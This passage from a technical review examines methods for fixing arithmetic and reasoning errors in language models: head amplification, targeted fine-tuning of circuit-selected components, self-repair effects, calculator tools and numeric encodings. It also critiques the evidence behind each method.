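The post doesn't try the simpler correction of subtracting a constant from the logit of Yes. This might work equally well if the model ranks the pairs correctly but is biased towards Yes on all of them, and it would require no knowledge of individual neurons. Switching off 50 random neurons would be another useful comparison, as would a test on questions unrelated to numbers.

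Some errors may instead begin in the embeddings, the vectors that tokens receive before the first layer. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) uses probes to read numbers from these vectors. The probes misread some tokens, which suggested that their embeddings don't follow the pattern the model uses for other numbers. Editing those embeddings reduced the error rate on additions involving the affected numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%.

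This is a more specific use of a mechanism than most, because the number code predicted which tokens would cause errors. However, the edit removed only about a quarter of the errors on those sums, so most must have had other causes.

### Amplifying reliable heads

Another approach is to strengthen the components that already favour the right answer. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, developed this approach on a programming task. After a line such as "print(str(str(454", a model has to close three parentheses, which it writes as a single token. All seven models in the study could close one or two parentheses, but GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, never closed three or four correctly.

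Rai and colleagues applied the output matrix to each head's output to see which of the four possible tokens it gave the highest logit. In CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing code, one head in layer 30 gave the right token the highest logit almost every time, while the full model was right 96% of the time. They therefore suggest that models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones. For example, if a reliable head adds 2 to the right token's logit and five unreliable heads each add 0.5 to the logit of the same wrong token, the wrong token ends up ahead, 2.5 to 2. Multiplying the reliable head's output by 1.5 raises its contribution to 3, which puts the right token ahead.

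Their method, RASTEER, works in three steps:

1. It ranks the heads by how reliably they favour the right token on training examples.
2. It multiplies the outputs of the highest-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, which the researchers choose on a separate set of examples.
3. It applies the same change to every prompt and at every token position.

Amplifying ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. Accuracy on one and two stayed almost perfect, so the heads weren't simply making a longer token more likely.

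The group also checked for side effects with HumanEval, a set of programming problems. With 20 heads amplified, CodeLlama-7b's score fell from 30.48% to 29.87% and Pythia-6.9b's rose from 10.36% to 10.97%, a difference of one problem in each case. Llama2-7b's rose from 11.58% to 17.07%. Amplifying up to 60 heads lowered CodeLlama-7b's and Pythia-6.9b's scores by 1 to 1.5 points.

For arithmetic, Rai and colleagues amplified the top 30 heads on prompts with two numbers and an operator, using numbers and answers up to 500. The table gives accuracy before and after amplification.

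| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.50% → 17.50% | 19.66% → 23.66% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 25.41% → 31.66% | 0% → 2.50% | 14.41% → 34.66% | 19.91% → 34.75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.33% → 84.33% | 87.91% → 88.00% | 74.08% → 80.08% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

The gains are much smaller than for parentheses. Pythia's accuracy on multiplication more than doubled, but the model still got about two-thirds of the products wrong. In Llama 3 8B, the most accurate of the three models, amplification removed about 23% of the errors in multiplication, 11% in addition and almost none in subtraction. This fits the account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which different neurons support different arithmetic problems. If the right answer depends on MLP neurons that vary from problem to problem, amplifying a fixed group of heads can have only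 a limited effect.

The size of the arithmetic test is unclear. Rai and colleagues describe 350 test questions, but several of the percentages, such as 25.41%, are impossible with that number. All of them would fit 1,200 questions, but then Llama 3 8B's gain in subtraction would be a single question.

The parentheses experiments also test whether knowing the circuit helps. As a baseline, the group ranked heads by activation patching, following Nikankin and colleagues, and amplified the most important ones. This worked about as well as RASTEER in models with more than a billion weights, but less well in the smaller GPT-2 models, where accuracy on four parentheses fell as the group amplified more heads.

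A further experiment in GPT-2 Medium suggests why. Amplifying RASTEER's top ten heads gave almost perfect accuracy on four parentheses, but also amplifying five heads from the circuit that act at earlier positions reduced accuracy to 4%. These five heads pass information to other components, and amplifying their output can distort what those components do with it. Amplifying a head can therefore reduce accuracy even when the task depends on that head.

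Different sets of heads can also work. In Pythia-6.9b, two groups of four heads, with no heads in common, each raised accuracy to about 100%. The only knowledge of the mechanism that RASTEER uses is which heads directly favour the right token, and it needs labelled examples to find them. For arithmetic, the researchers reported neither the circuit baseline nor a test of other abilities, so the evidence that they chose the right heads comes from the parentheses task.

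*Causal Head Gating* learns a gate for each head in Llama 3 models and uses it to classify heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant for a task, including mathematical reasoning. Closing the gates of the interfering heads would suppress the faulty mechanisms, whereas Rai and colleagues strengthen the sound ones.

### When other components compensate

Switching off a faulty component may have less effect than expected because later components can compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, but it tends to restore the model's original output whether that output was right or wrong.

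In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this when models recalled facts: after they ablated one attention layer, another contributed more. They also found that late MLPs push down the most likely token, and may do so less when an ablation weakens that token.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation for individual heads:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

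Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit of a token. If nothing compensates, ablating the head lowers the logit by 2. If the logit falls by only 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. The study tested Pythia-1B this way on a million tokens of its training text and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, though the repair was usually incomplete.

Perhaps 30% of this compensation comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the output matrix. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the vector, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. Some MLP neurons also erase what earlier components have written, so they erase less when that output is missing. Different neurons do this for different prompts, which makes the compensation hard to predict.

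Attention heads can have a similar effect. When GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name, three heads copy the name to the output, and two later "negative" heads make it less likely. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when the three copying heads are removed, the two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation for their loss, largely because they have less to suppress. Other heads act as backups and start to make the name more likely.

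Self-repair can therefore hide a faulty component that has a backup, and it can also counteract a boost to a good one. Suppose the right answer trails by 0.5 logits and a boost adds 1. If later components cancel 60% of the boost, the right answer still trails by 0.1. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes contributions simply add up and could overlook components that suppress others.

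The earlier the change, the more layers can respond to it. A change to layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B passes through another 21 layers before the model produces a token, so measuring its effect inside the network isn't enough. The studies of self-repair used facts, names and ordinary text, but the strength of self-repair in comparisons and arithmetic hasn't been measured yet.

### Choosing when to intervene

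A fixed change, such as steering the comparison heads in Qwen2.5-3B, also affects questions the model would have answered correctly. Intervening only when a probe predicts an error can limit the damage.

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) tested this on GSM8K word problems by inserting a cue into the model's written working. This adds text instead of changing activations directly, but it involves the same trade-off. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

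| Cue | Inserted every time | Inserted only when the probe predicts an error |
|---|---|---|
| Step | −1.59 | +0.91 |
| Check | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| Wait | −30.50 | −0.68 |

Applying the Step cue only when the probe flagged a solution as wrong avoided most of the harm, but the benefit was small. The cue corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that were flagged, but it also spoiled 14 correct solutions flagged by mistake, for a net gain of 12.

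Corrections to single digits can be more precise. Wen and colleagues compared their carry-based method with two alternatives on sums of three ten-digit numbers, using Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT. One alternative, from Sun and colleagues, flags an error and asks the model to try again. Wen and colleagues think this is hindered because the vectors from the wrong attempt stay in the model's memory, where attention heads can still read them, and because a gentle prompt rarely overturns an error that the model makes with high confidence.

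The other alternative trains a small network to predict the correct digit from the model's last layer, then replaces the model's digit with the prediction. This is an especially useful baseline because it doesn't require knowing how the model carries. Only errors that Wen and colleagues' method corrects and this network does not can count as evidence that understanding the carry mechanism helps.

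## Retraining only the parts a circuit analysis selects

Targeted tuning trains only the components that a circuit analysis has selected and freezes the rest. Unlike changes to activations, which need extra code on every run, it changes the model's weights once. It also differs from the probe loss for comparisons, which changed what the model learned to predict but did not restrict which weights could change. Researchers hope that targeted tuning will raise accuracy more than ordinary fine-tuning because it acts on the parts responsible for a task, and that it will do less harm to other abilities because most weights stay the same.

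But training any small set of weights leaves most of the model unchanged, so the model may keep its other abilities even if the analysis picked the wrong weights. None of the three studies described here, all on mathematics, trained an equal number of randomly chosen components for comparison, although each includes a partial substitute.

### Training the heads that bring in the numbers

Zhang and colleagues wrote sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" and kept those that LLaMA2-7B completed correctly. They paired each one with a sentence of the same form that contains no calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". Using path patching, they replaced one head's output with its output on the sentence without a calculation, held the other heads fixed, and measured the change in the correct answer's logit:

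effect = (patched logit − original logit) / original logit

If patching a head lowers the logit from 20 to 17.2, for example, the effect is −14%, which is what they measured for head 22 in layer 12. They counted a head as important if patching it lowered the logit by more than 5%. Fewer than 5% of the model's 1,024 heads qualified, mostly in layers 12 to 17. Some of these heads attend to the numbers and others to the operator.

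The group updated only the four matrices in each of the 32 heads with the largest effects, a total of 67 million weights, or about 1% of the model. The training data combined four sets of school word problems. As a baseline, the group trained every weight on the same data with the same settings. They did the same with LLaMA2-13B. The table gives accuracy in percent, with two general tests, MMLU and CSQA, on the right.

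| Model | Weights trained | GSM8K | AddSub | SingleEq | SVAMP | MMLU | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 14.6 | 30.5 | 65.4 | 34.7 | 46.0 | 59.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | All | 24.6 | 53.7 | 68.2 | 50.3 | 40.5 | 54.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 heads | 27.4 | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.8 | 46.4 | 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 28.7 | 33.7 | 76.6 | 45.7 | 54.8 | 67.3 |
| LLaMA2-13B | All | 44.6 | 62.2 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 50.2 | 62.0 |
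| LLaMA2-13B | 32 heads | 46.3 | 61.1 | 82.2 | 66.6 | 55.0 | 67.2 |

Tuning 32 heads did better than full training on three of the four sets of word problems, and full training did better on the fourth, AddSub. Scores on the general tests barely fell after tuning the heads, but fell by about 5 points after full training.

But full training may have been a weak baseline. Training the 32 heads together with all the MLPs, about 4.4 billion weights, raised accuracy on GSM8K to 29.2%, the highest score for LLaMA2-7B. MMLU fell to 43.9%, still above the 40.5% after full training. So changing most of the model's weights doesn't by itself explain why full training did worse.

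Training the other heads may do harm, which would support the group's selection. Or the shared settings may have suited partial training better. The group also multiplied the gradients of the selected heads in each layer by the total number of heads in that layer divided by the number being trained. If two of a layer's 32 heads were trainable, their gradients would be multiplied by 16, an increase that full training doesn't get.

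The number of heads trained made little difference. Training only the top eight raised GSM8K accuracy to 25.4%, slightly above full training, and training 64 raised it to 27.3%.

The group ranked the heads on sentences that the model completed correctly. A circuit found that way can have low error agreement, so the 32 heads could matter for correct answers without causing the wrong ones.

### Finding the token where a solution goes wrong

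When a model writes out a solution instead of giving a one-token answer, it can go wrong at any token, so researchers have no obvious position to analyse. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) therefore first looked for the token that leads to the wrong answer. They used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes templates from 100 GSM8K problems and fills them with different names and numbers.

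For each problem, the model first writes a solution by always choosing its top token. The researchers then sample less likely tokens to get a second solution, so that one is right and the other is wrong. They give the model longer and longer beginnings of the sampled solution and let it finish each one, again always choosing its top token. The pivotal token is the one that switches the final answer between right and wrong.

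In one problem about school pupils, Gemma-2-9B had correctly worked out the numbers of girls and boys and had just written that 6 girls were absent. It then reached a wrong answer if the next clause began with "but no" and the right answer if it began with "but the". The branching method looks for points like this, where the choice of token affects whether the answer is right. A simpler prefix method takes the first token at which the right and wrong solutions differ, which may be a comma that has no effect on the answer.

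The next step selects the components that favour the right token. Each MLP neuron and each query, key or value part of an attention head gets a mask value *m* between 0 and 1, which changes its output *h* to

*h*′ = (1 + *m*) × *h*

A mask value of 1 doubles the output, and a value of 0 leaves it alone. With the model's weights frozen, training adjusts the mask values to minimise

*L* = −(logit of right token − logit of wrong token) + λ Σ *m*

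The last term penalizes every amplified component. If λ is 0.005, doubling a neuron's output is worthwhile only if it widens the margin between the two tokens by more than 0.005 logits. The method selects the components that remain amplified.

Finally, the group trains only the weights of those components for up to 50 steps, again to widen the margin between the right and wrong tokens, and keeps the version that does best on a validation set. The approach builds on Rai and colleagues' proposal that unreliable components can outweigh reliable ones, but it changes the components' weights instead of multiplying their outputs by a fixed factor.

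The group also ran the last step without a mask, so training could change any component. The data and the loss stayed the same, so comparing the two runs shows how much the selection contributes. The table gives accuracy on GSM-Symbolic before training and the gain in percentage points with the branching method. LoRA is low-rank adaptation, which Yuchi and colleagues also used for fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | Share of components selected | Selected components | Any component | LoRA |
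|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 0.17% | +7.4 | +6.8 | +4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 1.59% | +11.4 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 0.44% | +4.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 0.25% | +5.5 | +6.7 | +0.7 |
| Average | 67.5% | | +7.2 | +7.5 | +6.8 |

Selecting which components to retrain didn't improve accuracy on average. Accuracy was slightly higher with the selected components in two models and slightly lower in the other two, and most of the differences were about as large as the variation between the three runs of each experiment.

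Choosing the right token mattered much more than selecting components. With the prefix method, the average gain was only 3.2 points when just the selected components were retrained and 4.8 points without selection. The branching method finds better training examples by letting the model finish its solutions and checking the answers. This step doesn't require a circuit analysis, so most of the benefit seems not to depend on one.

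The LoRA comparison is weaker evidence about selection, because the LoRA runs used whole problems, more training examples, and a different loss. Their results also depended heavily on the learning rate. The best setting raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 73.9% to 74.6%, and the worst cut it to 44.2%.

Training only the selected parts might still protect other abilities. With the branching method, training lowered scores on MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA by no more than 0.6 points, with or without a mask. With the poorer examples from the prefix method, training without a mask lowered Gemma-2-9B's TriviaQA score by 4.0 points, compared with 0.4 points with a mask. A mask may therefore limit the damage when the training examples are poor, though a random mask of the same size, which Prakash and colleagues didn't test, might do so too.

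The small percentages also make the selections look sparser than they are, because a single neuron and a whole part of an attention head each count as one component. The mask selected about 180 of Gemma-2-2B's 208 query heads, but these hardly affect the percentage because the model has about 240,000 MLP neurons.

The 2,000 test problems came from all 100 templates, while the training problems came only from templates on which the model scored below 80% (26 for Gemma-2-9B). The paper doesn't give separate results for the templates left out of training, so it's unclear whether the gains extend beyond new names and numbers to new kinds of problem.

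### Training units that seem to cause errors

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for the parts of a model that produce its errors, rather than the parts that favour right answers. They search only the MLPs of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each MLP in these models has three weight matrices, and they treat each row, which produces one number, as a separate unit.

The method works as follows:

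1. The researchers collect problems that the model gets wrong and have another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correct only the faulty steps. They also keep some problems that the model gets right.
2. They learn a mask that switches units off while the weights stay frozen. The loss rewards the corrected solutions and the solutions that were already right, and a limit on each matrix keeps the number of closed units small.
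3. They refine the mask by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it according to how good the resulting solutions are.
4. They switch units back on in groups if doing so costs little accuracy.
5. They train only the rows that are still switched off, using the corrected solutions. The rows are active again during this training.

The reinforcement-learning step is there because the earlier mask learns from fixed solutions, whereas a model writing freely can go wrong in other places. The masked model writes four solutions to each problem. Each gets a reward *r* for a correct final answer and for good reasoning, which another language model judges. The method then compares each solution with the other attempts at the same problem:

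advantage = (*r* − average *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

If two solutions score 1 and the other two score 0, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. Training then adjusts the mask to make the first two more likely and the other two less likely.

For a mixed set of errors on the GSM8K benchmark, the method selected 1.49% of the MLP rows in Qwen and 1.40% in Llama. Switching these rows off raised GSM8K accuracy from 80% to 84% in Qwen and from 73% to 76% in Llama. The next table shows the results after training. "Supervised selection" uses the units from step 2, without the later refinement, and "other tests" is the average of eight benchmarks.

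| Training | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, other tests | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 66.6% | 73% | 62.4% |
| LoRA | 88% | 66.8% | 50% | 56.6% |
| Supervised selection | 87% | 65.0% | 73% | 60.0% |
| Full method | 91% | 66.6% | 77% | 61.3% |

The full method beat LoRA by 3 points on Qwen, but the precision of that figure is uncertain. All the individual scores are whole numbers, and the average for the other tests is exactly the mean of their scores. This would fit tests of 100 questions each, which would make the lead three questions. If the group used all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, the lead would be about 40 questions. The group also used a single random seed for these experiments.

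On Llama, the lead over LoRA is 27 points, mainly because LoRA made the model much worse than it was before training. That drop suggests unsuitable settings or training data, so the comparison is a poor measure of what ordinary fine-tuning can do.

The comparison with supervised selection is better evidence that the choice of units matters. Both versions train selected rows on the same corrected solutions, and the full method scored 4 points higher on both models. However, the two selections may differ in size, and neither is random.

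#### Random units and narrow groups of errors

Liu and colleagues tested random units only by switching them off. They did this on four narrow sets of 100 problems. Gemini had generated each set by varying one problem that the model got wrong. They started from ten random masks with the same number of units and applied the same optimisation. Switching off the resulting units gave average accuracies of 0% to 13.5%, and no single mask exceeded 30%. Switching off the selected units gave 90% to 95%.

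This is strong evidence about the effect of switching units off, but it doesn't show what training the random units would do, because training can give a unit a new function.

The effect of switching off the selected units also depended on wording, especially in Qwen. Qwen's accuracy rose by an average of 87 points on the original problems, but by only 15 points on versions that Gemini had rephrased without changing the numbers or the method of solution. In Llama, the average gains were 75 and 46 points. Some units therefore seem to affect how the model responds to a particular wording more than how it solves that kind of problem.

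#### Gains beyond the repaired errors

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Training Qwen on its medical errors raised its GSM8K score from 80% to 86%, although the training data contained no school mathematics. LoRA training on the same data gave 85%. More than half of the 11-point gain from mathematical training could therefore come from something general, such as learning to reason concisely or to give the final answer in the expected form. But Llama's GSM8K score fell by a point after medical training.

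The medical results also show why accuracy on the errors targeted for repair can be misleading. In Llama, this accuracy rose from 0% to 81%, but accuracy on the MedMCQA benchmark stayed at 59%. About three-quarters of the targeted errors had been in the training data, so the model could score well on them by learning individual answers.

The paper reports that the models kept an average of 99.4% of their performance on other benchmarks across 20 experiments, 14 of which repaired only one narrow type of problem. After training on the mixed GSM8K errors, Qwen kept all of its average score and Llama kept 98.2%. Llama kept 95.8% after the medical training. When the group repaired five types of problem one after another in Llama, the earlier repairs mostly held, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, fell from 48% to 42%.

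### Calculation errors and reasoning errors

All three methods are tested mainly on word problems, which a model can get wrong without miscalculating. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a $200 leaf blower has a 20% discount, and the model wrote $200 − $20 = $180. The subtraction is right, but the discount should have been $40, so a better addition or subtraction circuit would not have corrected the answer.

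Prakash and colleagues looked through wrong solutions from their four models and found that most contained logical rather than arithmetic errors. The pivotal tokens in their study can be ordinary words, as in the problem about absent pupils. The gain of up to 11.4 points is therefore mostly evidence about reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues chose their heads using plain calculations, so their method is more closely connected to arithmetic. But their models could already do many short sums, giving the correct answer an average probability of 82% on the sentences used to find the heads. LLaMA2-7B still solved only 30.5% of AddSub, whose problems need only addition and subtraction. Much of its difficulty was probably in reading the problem or giving the answer in the right form, and training could have improved either.

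They also separated these skills inside the model by repeating the head search on GSM8K problems. For example, they paired a request to calculate a number of gigabytes with one to describe their location. Six of the ten most important heads were also among the most important for plain calculations. Ablating those six reduced accuracy by 56% on plain calculations and 52% on GSM8K. Ablating the other four reduced it by 2% on plain calculations and 26% on GSM8K.

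The four extra heads attend mostly to text, such as a full stop or the unit GB. One could train each group of heads separately and test both versions on plain sums and word problems. If the six shared heads improved the sums and the other four improved only the word problems, the analysis would have predicted which errors each repair corrects. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this, and they didn't test the trained models on any benchmark of plain sums.

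Liu and colleagues provide the most direct test of calculation. On Multi-Step Arithmetic, one of their eight other benchmarks, a model must evaluate an expression with several operations and no story. After the repair of GSM8K errors, Llama's GSM8K score rose from 73% to 77%, but its Multi-Step Arithmetic score fell from 73% to 68%. Qwen's Multi-Step Arithmetic score went from 98% to 97%. The repaired models solved more word problems without calculating better on this test.

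### Whether locating a behaviour helps to change it

Targeted tuning assumes that the best place to change a behaviour is where an analysis locates it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption with facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Causal tracing adds noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as the Space Needle, so that the model no longer gives the right city. It then restores the original activations of a few layers and measures what share of the right city's lost probability returns. This share, called the tracing effect, is the normalised patching effect computed with probabilities instead of logit differences.

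For the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.47, the effect would be about 0.51.

They then used ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP matrix, to make the model give a different answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. If causal tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to change at layers where its tracing effect is large.

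Across 652 facts, larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

One reason is that the edits scored above 96% on average at every layer the group tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Tracing may still have found the right layers, because a strong edit can override a fact from a layer that normally has little to do with it.

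Hase and colleagues also tried kinds of editing that are more like tracing. In the most similar one, the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise. Tracing results then had some relation to how well the edits worked, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. This kind of editing is arguably closer to a numeric repair, which also has to make the model give a right answer it currently misses.

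*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests that tracing predicts the best layers to edit better in some models than in others. It studied two models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that tracing picked out were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in later layers where tracing found little.

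Researchers can also choose which parts of a model to train by trying different ones and comparing the results. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) did this and reports better results than leading editing methods. The approach worked with models of up to 72 billion weights and with 100,000 edits. This kind of search doesn't require knowing how the model performs the task.

### What random heads can learn

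Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They selected the heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones and, unlike the studies of mathematics, compared them with 16 sets of randomly chosen heads.

Adding a fixed steering vector to each of the selected heads worked much better than doing the same to random sets of heads, many of which had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This looks like good evidence that the selected heads were special.

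They then trained the change at each set of heads to make true answers more likely than false ones. The update to the residual stream *r* after a layer was

*r*′ = *r* + (*a* · *o*) × *Wb*

Here *o* contains the outputs of the layer's heads, *W* is the matrix that writes them into the residual stream, and *a* and *b* are vectors learned in training. The entries of *b* are zero except those for the chosen heads, so training can add only to what those heads write. The factor *a* · *o* lets the size of the change depend on the input.

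With this training, the random heads did as well as the selected ones, except on multiple-choice questions, where the selected heads kept a slight advantage. Both did about as well as training the matrix *W* in every layer. Wang and Veitch also trained 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them worked as well as full training, and none of those five had stood out in the original analysis.

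As controls in their studies of arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues ablated random heads and Liu and colleagues switched off random units, and both found little effect. But Wang and Veitch also found that their random components had little effect before they trained them. A component that contributes nothing to a task at first may still be a good one to train for it.

But their result may not carry over to calculation. Truthfulness is a general tendency, so shifting the residual stream in roughly the right direction could improve many answers at once. The answer to an addition problem depends on both numbers, so a head that receives no information about either might be of little use even after training. The selected heads in LLaMA2-7B already attend to the numbers and the operator, which could give them an advantage.

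A small extension of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues would test this. One version would train 32 random heads from layers 12 to 17, and another 32 random heads from anywhere in the model. Each version would need several random draws, a separately chosen learning rate, and tests on both plain sums and word problems. If random heads from the same layers did as well as the selected ones, knowing the right layers would be enough. If heads from anywhere did as well, the benefit would come from training fewer weights, and the circuit analysis would have added nothing to the repair.

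## Alternatives: written working, external calculators and added circuits

Repairs based on circuit analysis should be compared with methods that don't require it. A model can write out its steps or pass the calculation to an external program. Developers can also change how numbers enter the network or build a calculator into its weights.

### Written working

Suppose a model has to multiply 4,262 by 59. With written working, it can write 4,262 × 50 = 213,100 and 4,262 × 9 = 38,358, then add the results to get 251,458. Each step is easier than computing the whole product at once.

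The gains can be very large. GPT-5's score on long multiplication rose from 14.2% to 97.8%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved nearly all of Mohsenvand's long sums and products. Scores this high require very reliable steps. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes 225 single-digit products, and a model that never corrected its mistakes would have to get about 99.99% of them right to match GPT-5's score.

The main drawback of written working is its length. Kreitner and colleagues found that models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens to solve one hard calculation, so a task with ten of them could take 50,000 to 300,000 tokens. Very small models may not benefit from written working. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved fewer of Mohsenvand's problems when it wrote out its working.

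Written working can also preserve an error. In the transcript from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote out its steps and still chose 9.11 over 9.8, because 11 exceeds 8. The steps didn't help because the model could already compare 11 with 8. A useful step would change how the numbers are written, such as by turning 9.8 into 9.80. A prompt could ask for that step even if nobody knew which components cause the error.

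In a transcript from the same paper, the model counts the letter r in "strawberry". It spelled the word as s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-y, leaving out an r, and then correctly counted two in its misspelling. A model can make the same kind of mistake with numbers. If it miscopies a digit in the first line, its answer will be wrong even if it does every later step correctly.

### Calling a calculator

A model with access to a calculator writes a short piece of code, and the system pauses the model, runs the code and adds the result to the text. The model trained in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* compared 9.8 with 9.11 by writing `print(9.8 > 9.11)`. The interpreter returned True, and the model answered 9.8.

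Python calculates exactly with whole numbers of any length, and its ordinary decimals are accurate to about 16 significant digits. But the model still has to call the tool when it needs to, write the right expression and copy the result correctly. The paper measured how often this whole process works on Calculator-6K, a set of generated questions such as the square of 34.31096597945637 or the distance between two points. An answer counted as right if it was within 0.001 of the true value. The table gives accuracy in percent on these questions and on GSM8K word problems.

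| Model | Tools | Calculator-6K | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 16.4 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Offered | 48.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Offered, after training to use them | 98.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 36.9 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Offered | 64.2 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Offered, after training to use them | 98.6 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | None | 44.0 | 95.4 |
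| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Offered | 76.2 | 95.1 |

The three models still got 51.3%, 35.8% and 23.8% of the calculations wrong when they had a calculator but no training in using it. These failure rates don't separate missing calculator calls from wrong expressions or badly formatted answers. Some questions are easy to turn into the wrong expression. For example, one asks for a number "divided by 86 plus" the product of two others. If a model put brackets around everything after "divided by", the calculator would correctly evaluate the wrong expression.

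Training almost eliminated these failures. The researchers used reinforcement learning on about 66,000 mathematical and factual questions, making two passes over the data on eight GPUs. The reward depended on the final answer, with penalties for the wrong format or excessive length. The training loss excluded the text that the tools returned, so the models learned to write tool calls and use the results without learning to imitate the interpreter.

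The Calculator-6K test questions came from the same generator as the training questions, so the 7B model's 98.6% may overstate how well it handles unfamiliar calculations. Some of the skill does carry over to MATH, a benchmark outside the training data, where the trained 7B model scored 81.2% and the untrained model with the same tools scored 62.8%. Part of that gain could come from better reasoning or formatting rather than better tool use. In a separate comparison, the 3B model's average accuracy on mathematics was 60.5% with the code interpreter and 42.8% without it.

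Tools can also have side effects. Merely offering the 7B model tools lowered its GSM8K accuracy by 4.2 points. During training, a measure of the variety in its output fell from about 1.6 to 0.2, whereas with the usual version of the training method, it levels off at around 0.6.

In a simpler design, a fixed program scans the text for an expression such as "4262 * 59 =", calculates the result and inserts it, so the model doesn't have to decide when to calculate. Sah (2026) used such a program as a baseline in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, and it answered all 1,200 test calculations correctly. The program needs no training or knowledge of the model. But it only works on expressions that appear in the text, so it can't help with a word problem until the model has written the right equation.

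The code `9.8 > 9.11` compares the numbers as decimals, so it returns True even when the user is asking about software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.8. A model that confuses the two readings therefore has to choose between them before it calls the calculator.

### Changing how numbers enter the network

When a number takes several tokens, developers can add a vector to each token to mark its place in the number, which makes it easier to line up units with units and tens with tens. According to Kreitner and colleagues, these position embeddings improve on ordinary tokens, but they don't produce perfect arithmetic or reduce the number of tokens each number takes.

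Other encodings give every number a single token. xVal multiplies one learned vector by the number's value. Because networks rescale their vectors at each layer, the value has to stay in a narrow range, which leaves little precision. FoNE uses Fourier features, placing each number on a series of circles whose periods are powers of ten. A network can then add two numbers by adding their angles, as in the Clock algorithm, but multiplication has no equivalent shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues argue mathematically that, to multiply, a network would have to recover the digits from the circles, multiply them, handle the carries and convert the result back into circles. Encoding the logarithm of each number makes multiplication easy but addition hard, and the group's attempts to combine both encodings in one model failed.

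Fourier encodings, which represent numbers as waves, are the alternative most closely related to research on learned mechanisms. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* found these waves in the number embeddings of several pretrained models. It also found them in the logits of GPT-2 XL after fine-tuning on multiplication, a task on which the model reached 74.58% accuracy. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) cites a 2025 result that building the waves into a model improves how well it learns arithmetic. It also reports that, in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether the waves develop. Knowing what models learn can therefore suggest a better input encoding, but using that encoding requires training the model on it instead of correcting an existing circuit.

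Kreitner and colleagues' own encoding, BitTokens, uses the 64 binary digits with which computers usually store decimals. One bit gives the sign, 11 give the exponent (which power of two the number starts from), and 52 give the fraction. Both 9.8 and 9.11 lie between 8 and 16, so they have the same exponent:

| Number | As a multiple of 8 | First seven fraction bits |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 1.225 | 0011100 |
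| 9.11 | 1.13875 | 0010001 |

The first difference is in the fourth bit, where 9.8 has a 1 and 9.11 has a 0. Comparing the bits of two positive numbers from left to right always identifies the larger one, however many decimal places each was written with. The network can't treat .11 as eleven, because it never receives the 11 as a separate piece.

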